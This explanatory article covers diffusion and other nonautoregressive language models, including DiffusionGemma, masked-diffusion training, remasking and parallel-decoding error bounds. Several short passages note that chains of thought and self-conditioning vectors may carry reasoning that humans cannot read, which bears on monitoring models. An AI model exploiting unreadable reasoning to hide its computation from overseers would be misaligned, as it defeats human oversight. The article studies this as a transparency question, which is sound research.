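# Nonautoregressive reasoning models: generating text in parallel instead of token by token

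## What is sequential token generation, and what would replace it?

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable a text is and uses those probabilities to choose what to write. It writes in tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed vocabulary. Almost all language models in use are autoregressive, meaning they generate tokens one at a time from left to right, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. A nonautoregressive model predicts or revises several tokens at once. Most current nonautoregressive models are diffusion language models, which learn to recover text from a corrupted version. To write, they start from noise or blanks and repeat that recovery.

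Companies pursue parallel generation mainly for speed, but it also matters for oversight. Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and people who read it to check the model assume that it follows the order in which the model worked. How far that assumption holds with parallel generation depends on the details of the sequential and parallel methods, starting with how a model produces a single token.

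### One token per pass

The model produces each token with one forward pass, which runs the input through all the layers of the network. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple form of the standard design, the transformer. The network converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. A stack of L layers then updates all these vectors. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at each position separately. An output layer turns the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The sampling program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

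Attention is a kind of weighted averaging. The layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the vector at each position i. It takes the inner product of qᵢ with the key of each position available to i, converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weighted sum of the corresponding values to update the vector at i. Causal attention makes only i and earlier positions available, while bidirectional attention makes all positions available. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, uses bidirectional attention in the part of the network that reads the sentence to be translated and causal attention in the part that writes the translation.

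Causal attention pays off in training. The whole training text is already there, and because no position receives information from its right, one pass can practise the prediction of every token without leaking the answers. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, a history of the field by a researcher who worked on early text diffusion, describes this as the recipe that scaled up into today's large models. Generation has no such shortcut, as the underlying formula makes plain:

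p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a text x is the product, over all its positions, of the probability of each token given the earlier ones. This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds exactly for any distribution over texts. Take the three tokens "Vielen", "Dank" and a full stop, as a German translation of "Thank you.":

p(Vielen, Dank, .) = p(Vielen) × p(Dank | Vielen) × p(. | Vielen, Dank)

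With invented values of 0.4, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.342. The middle factor has to be conditioned on the opening word because "Dank" is almost certain after "Vielen" but almost impossible after "Danke", which opens another common translation, "Danke schön." The model can compute that factor only after the sampling program has chosen the opening word, so generating three tokens takes three passes, and generating a thousand takes a thousand.

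### Why writing more tokens adds computation

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Li and colleagues argue that useful information in the intermediate steps cannot fully explain why it helps, because models also improve when the prompt merely tells them to think step by step, and even when the worked examples in the prompt contain wrong reasoning. They attribute the improvement to the amount of computation a model can do in sequence.

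Within one pass, information climbs through L layers and then stops. L is the same for a short sum and for a long proof. A longer prompt makes the computation wider without making it deeper, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, put it, and depth grows only when the model produces a token that then goes back in at the bottom as input. A network of 50 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can apply up to 50,000 layers in succession, with a written token at every join. (Autoregressive models also store vectors from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. The store does not lengthen the chain, because each layer reads only what the layer below it produced.)

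Earlier work in complexity theory had shown that a transformer of constant depth, answering directly, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Li and colleagues prove that with T steps of chain of thought, such a transformer can compute anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can, provided the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the input length adds significant power on inherently sequential problems.

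The standard example of such a problem is composing permutations, for example working out where each of five objects ends up after a long list of shuffles. A model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle has only one easy step to do at a time. Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task and on two others that probably resist parallel computation, repeated squaring and evaluating logic circuits. The networks succeeded with a chain of thought once their depth passed a small threshold, but without one they needed many layers or failed. Shallow networks could do modular addition, which parallelises well, without a chain of thought.

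These theorems concern what some transformer could compute, and the separation between the two cases rests partly on widely believed but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. He and colleagues studied existing models and proved that replacing a transformer's chain with anything that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as filler tokens, limits accuracy to the best a constant-depth circuit can reach on the task. In their experiments with even permutations of five objects, small transformers solved every input length with their chain and fell to chance, one in 60, without it. On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the chain's tokens did as much harm as erasing it, while shuffling its sentences did none.

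The benchmark result is weaker than the one on permutations. It shows that these models rely on their chains, but not that the problems require one, since nobody knows how well a single pass could do on contest mathematics. The proofs also don't require the chain to be readable or to reflect how the model reached its answer. This matters for oversight, because a chain can carry the computation in a form that no human could follow.

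### Three separate departures

People often use "parallel generation" to refer to three different changes: predicting many positions at once, revising a draft repeatedly, and reasoning in vectors. A system can make any of these changes without the others.

A model that predicts many positions at once produces several tokens in a single pass. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Bradbury and colleagues, 2017) describes a translation model that does this in its purest form, producing every word of the output sentence in the same pass with no later correction.

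A model that revises can overwrite tokens it has already generated. An autoregressive reasoning model can write that its last step was wrong and try again, but the wrong step stays in the text, and everything after it depends on it. Predicting tokens in parallel over several passes does not guarantee the ability to revise. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the basic procedure in masked diffusion, where a special symbol marks each blank. The procedure fills the blanks in rounds and does not change a position once it is filled.

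In latent reasoning, a model passes vectors from one step to the next instead of the readable tokens of an ordinary chain of thought. Vectors can hold much more than tokens, but nobody can read them directly. The steps may still run strictly one after another.

DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, predicts tokens in parallel and can revise them. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), the model starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and refines it over repeated passes, and any position can change until the canvas is finished. The model also feeds its predicted distributions, as vectors, from one pass into the next, a technique known as self-conditioning. Determining how much reasoning those vectors carry requires experiments, because the design alone doesn't show it.

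| System | Several positions per pass | Can change tokens already written | Feeds vectors from its output back in as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoregressive model | No | No | No |
| Translation model of Gu and colleagues | Yes, the whole sentence | No | No |
| Basic masked diffusion, as in Zhong and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| DiffusionGemma | Yes, 256 | Yes, within the current canvas | Yes |
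| Left-to-right latent reasoner | No | No | Yes |

Nor does a model have to be parallel throughout. Most practical diffusion models are sequential between blocks and parallel within them, as Zhong and colleagues note. They divide the text into blocks and apply the same chain rule as before, with a block in the place of a token:

log p(x) = Σ_b log p(block b | all earlier blocks)

DiffusionGemma works this way. It uses causal attention for the prompt and the finished text, and bidirectional attention on the canvas, the block it is generating. When a canvas is complete, the model adds it to the context and can no longer change it. This scheme would be ordinary autoregression if each block were one token, and fully parallel if a single block covered the whole text. "Nonautoregressive" therefore describes a range of designs.

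A text of 1,024 tokens fills four of DiffusionGemma's canvases. The model averages about 12 passes per canvas, plus one pass between canvases to encode the finished block, for a total of about 51. An autoregressive model would make 1,024. Making fewer passes speeds up generation, but it also leaves the model about a twentieth as many successive passes in which to compute while reasoning. Each pass on a canvas gives the next one far more than a single token, however, so the count alone does not show how much serial computation the model gives up.

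### From translation to reasoning models

The pre-2025 results in this account show where the designs came from, but they provide little evidence of what current systems can do.

Research on parallel generation began in earnest with machine translation, where the source sentence already determines most of the output. Gu and colleagues removed the causal mask from the part of the transformer that generates the translation, so that all output positions could exchange information. The network then needed the translation's length in advance, so they predicted how many output words each source word would account for. They also trained on translations from an autoregressive model, which vary less than human ones. Their system translated roughly ten times faster than its autoregressive teacher and scored at best 2.0 points lower on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The problem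 in the German example above held it back, because a model that chooses every word independently cannot allow both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" without also allowing "Danke Dank".

Repeated refinement was an early remedy, and it exposed a trade-off between speed and quality that diffusion models still face. *End-to-End Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (2018) describes a system by Lee and colleagues that drafted a translation and then refined it over several rounds. With one round, it ran 16 times faster than the autoregressive baseline. Its quality peaked at 20 rounds, when it was barely faster than the baseline. Other researchers generated text by mask filling, the training exercise of the 2018 language model BERT. Their method started from blanks, kept the most confident predictions, blanked out the rest and repeated. *Neural Machine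 Translation* (2020) describes a compromise from the same period that generated a fixed number of successive words at each step, much as block designs do now.

Diffusion came to text from image generation, where a network learns to remove noise step by step. Dieleman dates the first text versions to 2021. These were discrete, meaning they corrupted text by swapping tokens for other symbols. In 2022 a wave of continuous models followed, which added numerical noise to the vectors that represent tokens. After 2023 almost all new work returned to discrete methods. In May 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto had found a continuous model to be 64 times less efficient to train than an autoregressive one, which may be one cause of the shift. Dieleman, who had worked on two of the continuous models, offers this and his other explanations as speculation. Continuous methods revived in 2026, and he thinks this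 is largely because they are easier to compress into very few steps.

In 2025 diffusion language models became large enough to compare meaningfully with ordinary chatbots. LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. The startup Inception showed a first prototype of its commercial model Mercury early that year, and Google presented Gemini Diffusion in May. Most of the stronger models since then were made by retraining a finished autoregressive model to fill in blocks, which is cheaper than training from scratch.

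In 2026, Inception launched Mercury 2, which the company describes as the first diffusion-based reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. DiffusionGemma followed in June. Google DeepMind converted it from the autoregressive Gemma 4, using less than a tenth of the original training tokens. It kept Gemma's "thinking mode", in which the model writes a chain of thought before its reply, but it generates that chain in blocks of 256 tokens.

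The newest model is Mercury 3, which Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* announced on 19 October 2026 as more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury. Inception takes this as proof that diffusion scales as autoregression did. The evidence does not fully support this claim, because the headline comparison is with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Inception itself classes as speed-optimised models. Constantin (2026) also points out in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are the company's own.

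## How does a diffusion language model write text?

Every diffusion language model uses two processes. The forward process gradually corrupts a real text until none of the original remains, and it needs no neural network. The reverse process starts from fully corrupted text and turns it back into readable text, with a neural network predicting the original tokens at each step. In the forward process, masked diffusion replaces tokens with the same blank symbol, while uniform diffusion replaces them with random tokens from the vocabulary. The type of replacement determines whether the model can later correct what it has written.

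### Training on blanks

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), is the usual reference design for masked diffusion. Training corrupts each text by drawing a random number t between 0 and 1, then replacing each token with a blank with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.1, about a tenth of the tokens are blank, and at t = 1, all of them are. BERT also learned by filling in blanks, but the share of blanks was fixed. A model that writes whole texts starts with only blanks, so it needs practice at every level of corruption.

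The network is a transformer with bidirectional attention. In one pass, it computes a probability distribution over the vocabulary for every blank. It does not take t as an input, and does not need to, because the correct distribution for a blank depends only on the visible tokens.

Training adjusts the network to lower this loss:

L(θ) = −E[ (1/t) · Σᵢ log p_θ(x₀ⁱ | x_t) ], with the sum over the blank positions i

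Here x₀ is the original text, x_t is the corrupted text, and E is the average over texts, values of t and random choices of blanks. The logarithm is the ordinary cross-entropy penalty, which is zero when the network gives the original token a probability of one and grows as that probability falls. Visible tokens add nothing to the loss. In an invented example, an eight-token sentence has four blanks, and the network gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. The four penalties add up to 2.4, and dividing by t = 0.5 gives a loss of 4.8.

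*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains that dividing by t compensates for the number of blanks. A text of n tokens has tn blanks on average, so without this weight a lightly corrupted text would add little to the total penalty because it has few blanks. With the weight, each text adds roughly n times its average penalty per blank. The weight is 1/t because this schedule is linear, meaning the share of blanks rises in proportion to t. Other schedules need other weights.

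The weighted loss also equals the expected total penalty for writing the text one token at a time in a random order. When k blanks remain, the next one to fill is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected penalty for that step is the average over the k blanks. Adding these averages from k = n down to k = 1 gives the weighted loss. Masked diffusion therefore trains the network on every order of writing, including left to right. The loss is also an upper bound on the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the text, so lowering the loss raises a guaranteed minimum for the text's probability, whereas autoregressive training raises the probability directly.

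To turn the trained network into a chatbot, Nie and colleagues trained it further on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses, blanking out tokens only in the responses. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps this design in iLLaDA, which is also a fully bidirectional masked model with 8 billion parameters. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the family up to 100 billion parameters.

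### Filling the blanks

To answer a prompt, LLaDA's sampling program appends a row of blanks of a chosen length and fills them in over a chosen number of steps, N. Time runs backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 in N equal steps. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank. The program keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next step. In theory it should choose which predictions to keep at random, but in practice it usually keeps those with the highest probability.

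In the following example, the prompt is "Where did she leave the key?", the answer has eight positions, and N is four, so each pass fills two blanks. The probabilities are invented, and "(end)" stands for the marker that ends the answer.

| Pass | Most likely token for each blank | Canvas after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She 0.93, left 0.71, it 0.78, under 0.34, the 0.52, mat 0.21, full stop 0.60, (end) 0.88 | She □ □ □ □ □ □ (end) |
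| 2 | left 0.86, it 0.84, under 0.36, the 0.58, mat 0.22, full stop 0.95 | She left □ □ □ □ . (end) |
| 3 | it 0.97, under 0.41, the 0.74, mat 0.24 | She left it □ the □ . (end) |
| 4 | under 0.50, mat 0.45 | She left it under the mat . (end) |

The probability of the full stop rises from 0.60 to 0.95 once the end marker is to its right, information that a left-to-right model would not have. The words that carry the answer are filled in last. Before the fourth pass, the canvas is a grammatical sentence with two blanks, and the network may give "in" and "drawer" almost the same probabilities as "under" and "mat". A program that drew both tokens at random in that pass could produce "in the mat", the same kind of clash as "Danke Dank".

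The number of passes, N, can be chosen freely to trade speed against quality. To write eight tokens, the program could use eight passes and place one token at a time, in an order that depends on the network's confidence, or use one pass and place all eight together.

### Why a placed token stays in place

The rule against changing a placed token follows from the corruption process, which leaves each position with either its original token or a blank. Any visible token must therefore be the original, so a reverse process that exactly undoes the corruption never changes it. The corruption process also determines how likely a blank is to be filled. A position is blank with probability t at time t and with probability s at the earlier time s. Going back from t to s, a blank therefore stays blank with probability s/t and receives a token with probability (t − s)/t. In the second pass of the example,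 t is 0.75 and s is 0.5, so two thirds of the six blanks remain.

During generation, the tokens on the canvas come from the network's own predictions, so they can be wrong. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that could begin with "They sell" or "She sells". A masked diffusion model that chooses both words in one pass may write "She sell". Every later pass then treats the mistake as correct, just as an autoregressive model builds on its earlier mistakes.

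Nie and colleagues use "remasking" to mean discarding some of the predictions made in the current pass and masking those positions again. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) describes LLaDA as masking low-confidence predictions again after each step and refining them over several rounds, which is easy to mistake for revising earlier text. In LLaDA's published procedure, any token already in place at the start of a pass is treated as fully certain and is not changed.

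Wang and colleagues' method, ReMDM, changes the reverse process so that at each step, a visible token turns back into a blank with some probability σ. The program fills the existing blanks a little faster to keep the overall share of blanks on schedule. If a step should raise the visible share from 50% to 75%, the program ordinarily fills half of the blanks. With σ = 0.1, a tenth of the visible tokens go blank, which leaves 45% of the text visible, so the program has to fill 60% of the original blanks to reach 75%. Because the average level of corruption at each time stays the same, the method works with masked models that have already been trained.

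Reopening tokens at random would waste effort on good ones, so one variant is more likely to reopen tokens that the network gave a low probability when the program placed them. Under the published formula, a token placed at 0.44 is only about 1.6 times as likely to be reopened as one placed at 0.93. The program also doesn't update that probability when a later token turns an earlier one into nonsense. Another variant first writes a complete enough draft, then holds the share of blanks constant for a while as it repeatedly reopens and refills parts of the text. With plenty of context now available, the network will probably replace a bad token with a better one and restore a good one.

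Wang and colleagues tested ReMDM on models that write web text without a prompt, in passages of up to 1,024 tokens. As they added passes, text quality rose until it almost matched that of an autoregressive model with the same architecture. With few passes, quality fell less than with other sampling methods. The experiments show that being unable to revise had limited the quality of masked models' unprompted text. They do not test whether remasking repairs an error in an argument or a calculation.

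### Corruption with random tokens

Uniform diffusion allows revision from the start. For a canvas of C tokens, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives the forward process as

P(x_t | x₀) = ∏ᵢ [ κ_t · δ(x_tⁱ, x₀ⁱ) + (1 − κ_t) / V ]

where V is the size of the vocabulary and δ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Each token survives with probability κ_t. Otherwise the process redraws it from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely. κ_t falls from 1 for clean text to 0 for pure noise. (Masked diffusion fits the same scheme, except that the blank receives all of the remaining probability.)

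On a canvas of 256 tokens, κ = 0.25 keeps 64 original tokens on average and redraws the other 192. The number kept typically varies by about seven either way. Because DiffusionGemma's vocabulary has 262,000 tokens, a redrawn token matches the original by chance in fewer than one such canvas in a thousand. The canvas is gibberish with a few scattered fragments of sense, since only about 16 of the 255 pairs of neighbouring tokens and about four of the 254 runs of three survive intact.

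A masked canvas at the same level would also show about 64 original tokens, but its blanks would mark exactly where the damage is. Here nothing marks it, and the network has to infer from the context which tokens belong. This is easier than it sounds, because a random token rarely fits its surroundings. Let p be the probability that the original token at some position is the one now standing there, judging by the rest of the canvas alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this token has survived from the original is

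κp / (κp + (1 − κ)/V)

At κ = 0.25, the token is 99% likely to be a survivor even when p is as low as one in a thousand. Errors made during generation are harder to find because they come from the network's own predictions, which usually fit the context fairly well.

In training, Google DeepMind drew t uniformly between 0 and 1, gave each token a probability t of being replaced by a random one, and summed the cross-entropy over all 256 positions of the canvas, without a 1/t weight. This trains the network to keep correct tokens and replace wrong ones, which a masked model is never trained to do. During generation, the network produces a new distribution for every position in every pass, including positions already filled. The reverse process can turn any token into any other because the forward process can.

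However, the prediction task is harder than filling marked blanks. This may be one reason Wang and colleagues still described masking in 2025 as the best-performing kind of discrete diffusion.

### DiffusionGemma from prompt to finished text

DiffusionGemma first reads the prompt once, with causal attention, and stores the key and value vectors of every prompt token in a key-value cache, which stays the same while the model works on a canvas. The sampling program then draws 256 random tokens as the starting canvas and sets a matrix S, which will carry the self-conditioning signal, to zero.

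Each denoising step starts with a pass through the same network. This time attention is bidirectional among the 256 canvas positions, which can also attend to the stored prompt. The network outputs a table of about 67 million scores, called logits, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The program divides the logits by a temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which turns each row into probabilities that add up to one.

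A temperature below one sharpens the distribution, shifting probability toward the likelier candidates. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.8 changes them to 0.62 and 0.38, and a temperature of 0.4 changes them to 0.73 and 0.27. The temperature falls linearly from 0.8 at the first step to about 0.4 at the 48th, the last one allowed, so less likely candidates have a better chance in early steps. Most canvases finish before the 48th step. By the published formula, one that finishes after 12 steps ends at a temperature of about 0.71.

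Next, the program draws a candidate token for each position from that position's distribution. It keeps the candidates at the positions where the network's predictions are most certain, up to a fixed limit on total uncertainty, and puts new random tokens everywhere else. It repeats this selection for the whole canvas at the next step, so it can replace tokens it kept earlier.

The canvas alone would therefore lose a great deal between steps. Where the network rates "mat" slightly above "drawer", the position may end the step with a random token and no trace of either word. Self-conditioning keeps that information. The program computes

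S = softmax(logits / τ) · W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix, whose rows are the vectors that represent the tokens of the vocabulary. Each row of S is an average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. With "mat" at 0.55 and "drawer" at 0.45, the row is 0.55 times the vector for "mat" plus 0.45 times the vector for "drawer". At the start of the next pass, the model sends S through a small extra network and adds the result to the vectors of the canvas tokens.

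*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026), a study from Google DeepMind itself, describes the canvas and S together as the bottleneck between steps, because everything one step passes to the next goes through them. The formula pulls S towards directions that correspond to real tokens, which matters for attempts to read S.

The network has to work with and without this signal, because S is zero in the first step. In the fine-tuning code that Google DeepMind released with the model, half of the training examples use an S from an earlier pass and the other half use zeros.

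Masked models can do something similar with "soft tokens", which replace a blank's vector with a mixture of that vector and a weighted average of the vectors of the most likely tokens. The position stays undecided, but the next pass can use what the last one computed about it. Earlier methods trained the network to handle such mixtures. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu, 2026) presents a way to use them in existing models without further training, by setting the direction and length of the mixed vector separately.

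In every pass after the first, DiffusionGemma's program checks whether it can stop. It stops if the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous pass and the average entropy per position is at most 0.005. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and this limit adds up to less than the uncertainty of two coin tosses over a whole canvas. When both conditions hold, or after 48 passes at most, the program outputs the most likely token at each position. It takes about 12 passes on average. With thinking mode on, the average ranges from about 9 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to about 17 on contest programming problems from Codeforces.

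Google DeepMind illustrates revision with the expression 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², which equals −25. The prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4, the autoregressive model, first wrote −1, then reached −25 in its reasoning and had to append a correction. DiffusionGemma also favoured −1 at first, but it changed to −15 in the next step and then to −25 as the reasoning formed further along the same canvas. It finished in five steps. Both models had their thinking mode switched off. The example, which the developers chose, shows that later text can correct earlier text on a canvas, but not how often this happens.

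The network processes each finished canvas with causal attention and adds the resulting keys and values to the cache. The program then draws a new random canvas, and the cycle repeats until a canvas contains the marker that ends the model's turn.

### What generating in blocks gains and gives up

*Can You Detect the Difference?* notes that LLaDA processes the full sequence again at each step. LLaDA has to do this because its attention is bidirectional across the prompt and answer together, so a new token anywhere can change the vectors everywhere, and stored keys and values would be out of date after every pass.

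To roughly estimate the saving, suppose the prompt has 4,096 tokens, the answer has 1,024, and both designs make 48 denoising passes in total. A full-sequence model processes 5,120 positions in each pass, or about 246,000 in total. A model built like DiffusionGemma processes the prompt once, 256 positions in each denoising pass, and each of the first three finished canvases once more. That is about 17,000 positions, or about one-fourteenth as many.

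Blocks also remove the need to set a length in advance. DiffusionGemma adds canvases for as long as the answer requires, whereas LLaDA's user has to set the number of blanks before generation starts. Nie and colleagues padded short training responses with end markers so that LLaDA would learn to fill unused space with them, and they report that the results depend little on the chosen length. But the padding made end markers so common in training that always keeping the most confident predictions would place far too many of them. To prevent this, Nie and colleagues had the chatbot version fill its answer in blocks from left to right. These blocks control only the order of filling, since the whole answer, at its preset length, remains in the input, and they don't enable caching.

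The tradeoff is that DiffusionGemma cannot revise earlier canvases. Canvases end every 256 tokens, even mid-sentence. If a sentence begins at position 250, its first seven tokens are fixed before the rest is generated.

The stored vectors are also one-directional. While the model works on a canvas, early tokens can draw on later ones, but the vectors it caches come from a causal pass, in which each token draws only on earlier context. Later canvases therefore rely on a left-to-right reading of text that the model wrote using context from both directions. The model can add each canvas to the cache without recomputing anything before it, which keeps the computation for long chains of thought manageable.

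The model also wastes some computation at the end of an answer. A 300-token reply takes two canvases of 256 tokens each, so the model refines 256 positions in the second canvas to produce only 44 useful tokens. Smaller canvases would reduce this waste, but they would also give the model a shorter span in which to plan ahead and change its earlier words.

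## Why do tokens chosen at the same time conflict, and how is this limited?

In each denoising step, the sampling program draws every token separately after the pass has ended, so no token can depend on another drawn in the same step. Tokens that have to match may therefore clash, as in "Danke Dank".

Suppose a sentence begins "She moved to", two blanks remain, and the right continuation is "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. The correct distribution for the first blank is then 50% "New" and 50% "Los", and for the second it is 50% "York" and 50% "Angeles". Separate draws produce four pairs equally often:

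| Pair | Correct probability | Probability with separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 50% | 25% |
| Los Angeles | 50% | 25% |
| New Angeles | 0% | 25% |
| Los York | 0% | 25% |

Half of the results are wrong, even though the network's prediction for each blank is exactly right. Attention does not prevent this, because although the vectors at both blanks may encode that the options are these two cities, the program chooses between them only after the pass. If the program placed only "New" and ran another pass, "York" would be almost certain.

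According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, drawing tokens separately can cause local inconsistencies and grammatical clashes in the model's text. A network that output one distribution over pairs of tokens would avoid this, but with DiffusionGemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, the table for a single pair of positions would need about 69 billion entries.

Tokens chosen at the same time can conflict even when each is the most likely one for its position. If the right continuation is "New York" 30% of the time, "New Orleans" 30% and "Los Angeles" 40%, the most likely first word is "New" and the most likely second word is "Angeles", so choosing them separately gives "New Angeles".

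### How much the separate draws lose

Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, split the error of a masked diffusion model into two parts. Model error arises when the network's distribution for a single position is wrong. Joint dependence error arises when the program draws tokens independently that are not independent, and it would remain even with a perfect network. Its size is a quantity called the total correlation:

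TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes. The first term adds up the entropies of the single positions, and the second is the joint entropy, which treats the whole combination as one outcome. In the example with two cities, each position has two equally likely tokens, so its entropy is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The pair also has only two possible outcomes, so its entropy is log 2. The total correlation is log 2 + log 2 − log 2 = log 2, which is the entropy the program adds by choosing the second word independently when the first should have determined it.

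The total correlation is also the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct distribution over combinations and the one that separate draws produce. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and here it is zero only if the tokens are independent given the text already visible. Each new token adds to that text and so changes what the remaining tokens depend on. Once "New" is visible, the second blank has almost no entropy left, so the model can safely fill it alongside other tokens.

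The sampling program cannot calculate the total correlation during generation because the network does not output the probabilities of combinations of tokens, which are needed to compute the joint entropy. Decoding methods have to estimate or limit the total correlation from other information.

### Accepting only confident predictions

Fast-dLLM, a common decoding method for masked models, fills every position whose most likely token has a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. The other positions stay blank until a later pass. If no position qualifies, the method fills the one whose top token is most probable.

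Tokens that are each nearly certain to be right are unlikely to conflict. If two tokens are each right with probability 0.99, both are right with probability at least 0.98, however they depend on each other. This lower bound weakens as the number of tokens grows. For ten tokens at 0.9 each, it falls to zero, because the errors could be spread out so that one token is always wrong.

Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, work out how far such a guarantee reaches. If the least confident of n tokens has probability c, then the combination of the most likely tokens is also the most likely combination whenever

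(n + 1)(1 − c) < 1

At a confidence of 0.9, the guarantee covers up to eight tokens. A fixed threshold of 0.9 may accept far more, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Kasa and colleagues' own rule uses all n confidences instead of only the lowest, c. It adds them up, subtracts n − 1, and accepts the set if the result exceeds 1 − c. With confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.7, the result is 0.67, which is more than 0.30, so the rule accepts all four tokens. A rule based only on the lowest confidence would stop at three. On LLaDA, their rule raised throughput by up to 37% at comparable accuracy. They also prove that no rule can guarantee more from the confidences alone, without information about how the tokens depend on each other.

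The guarantee assumes that the network's confidences are accurate. It covers only the most likely combination, so random draws may not match.

Setting the threshold too low sharply reduces accuracy. *Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lowered Fast-dLLM's threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 on LLaDA. The model's score fell from 43.3% to 27.4% on HumanEval and from 40.2% to 24.8% on MBPP, two sets of Python programming problems.

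### Limiting the total entropy

Ben-Hamu and colleagues derive a limit that adapts to the number of tokens. A combination of tokens determines each token in it, so it is at least as uncertain as its most uncertain member:

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≥ maxᵢ H(Xᵢ)

Putting this lower limit into the definition of the total correlation gives an upper limit on the loss:

TC(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ Σᵢ H(Xᵢ) − maxᵢ H(Xᵢ)

The network's output provides everything on the right-hand side. The program sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts as many as it can while the sum minus the maximum stays within a chosen bound. DiffusionGemma uses a bound of 0.1. For five positions with entropies of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.6, the calculation runs as follows:

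| Positions accepted | Highest entropy among them | Sum minus maximum | Within 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | No |

The program accepts four tokens and leaves the fifth for another pass, when the other four may make its prediction more certain.

The rule subtracts the largest entropy, so the most uncertain token in the set adds nothing to the value compared with the bound. The program can therefore always accept at least one token, and it can accept one uncertain token alongside others that are nearly certain. If the fourth entropy had been 0.6 instead of 0.08, the program would still have accepted that position. In the example with two cities, however, both words are uncertain. Accepting them together would give a value of 0.69, far above the bound, so the program would place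 one and leave the other for later.

The rule is sometimes too cautious. If one blank could be "black" or "white" and another, in an unrelated clause, could be "open" or "shut", their total correlation is zero. But the entropies are the same as for the two cities, so the program still delays filling one of them.

It can also be too permissive, because it uses the network's own distributions in place of the correct ones, so a wrong prediction with low entropy passes easily. Ben-Hamu and colleagues rely on evidence that predictions with low entropy tend to have low model error. The bound also applies only to a single step, while errors add up over all the steps of a text. Even within one step, a total correlation of 0.1 allows the probability of a given outcome to shift by up to about 22 percentage points, by Pinsker's inequality.

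Ben-Hamu and colleagues tested the method on the base versions of LLaDA and of Dream, a masked model with 7 billion parameters. On two programming and two mathematics benchmarks, it made generation roughly two to three times faster than placing one token per pass, without lowering accuracy. Placing a fixed number of tokens per pass lowered quality quickly because the program then accepted as many tokens in hard passages as in easy ones.

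### Using attention and the network's inner layers

Confidence and entropy describe each position separately. Several methods from 2026 extract more information from the same pass.

He, Liu and colleagues found that masked models tend to be most confident about tokens near the two ends of a solution. Because the end follows a familiar format, a model can become confident about a number there before it has filled in the supporting calculation. In one of their examples, the model filled in $1,330 early, but the correct answer was $1,430. Delaying the final answer until all other tokens were filled in raised accuracy from 57.0% to 62.3%. Also filling in the inputs of each calculation before its result raised accuracy to 72.0%.

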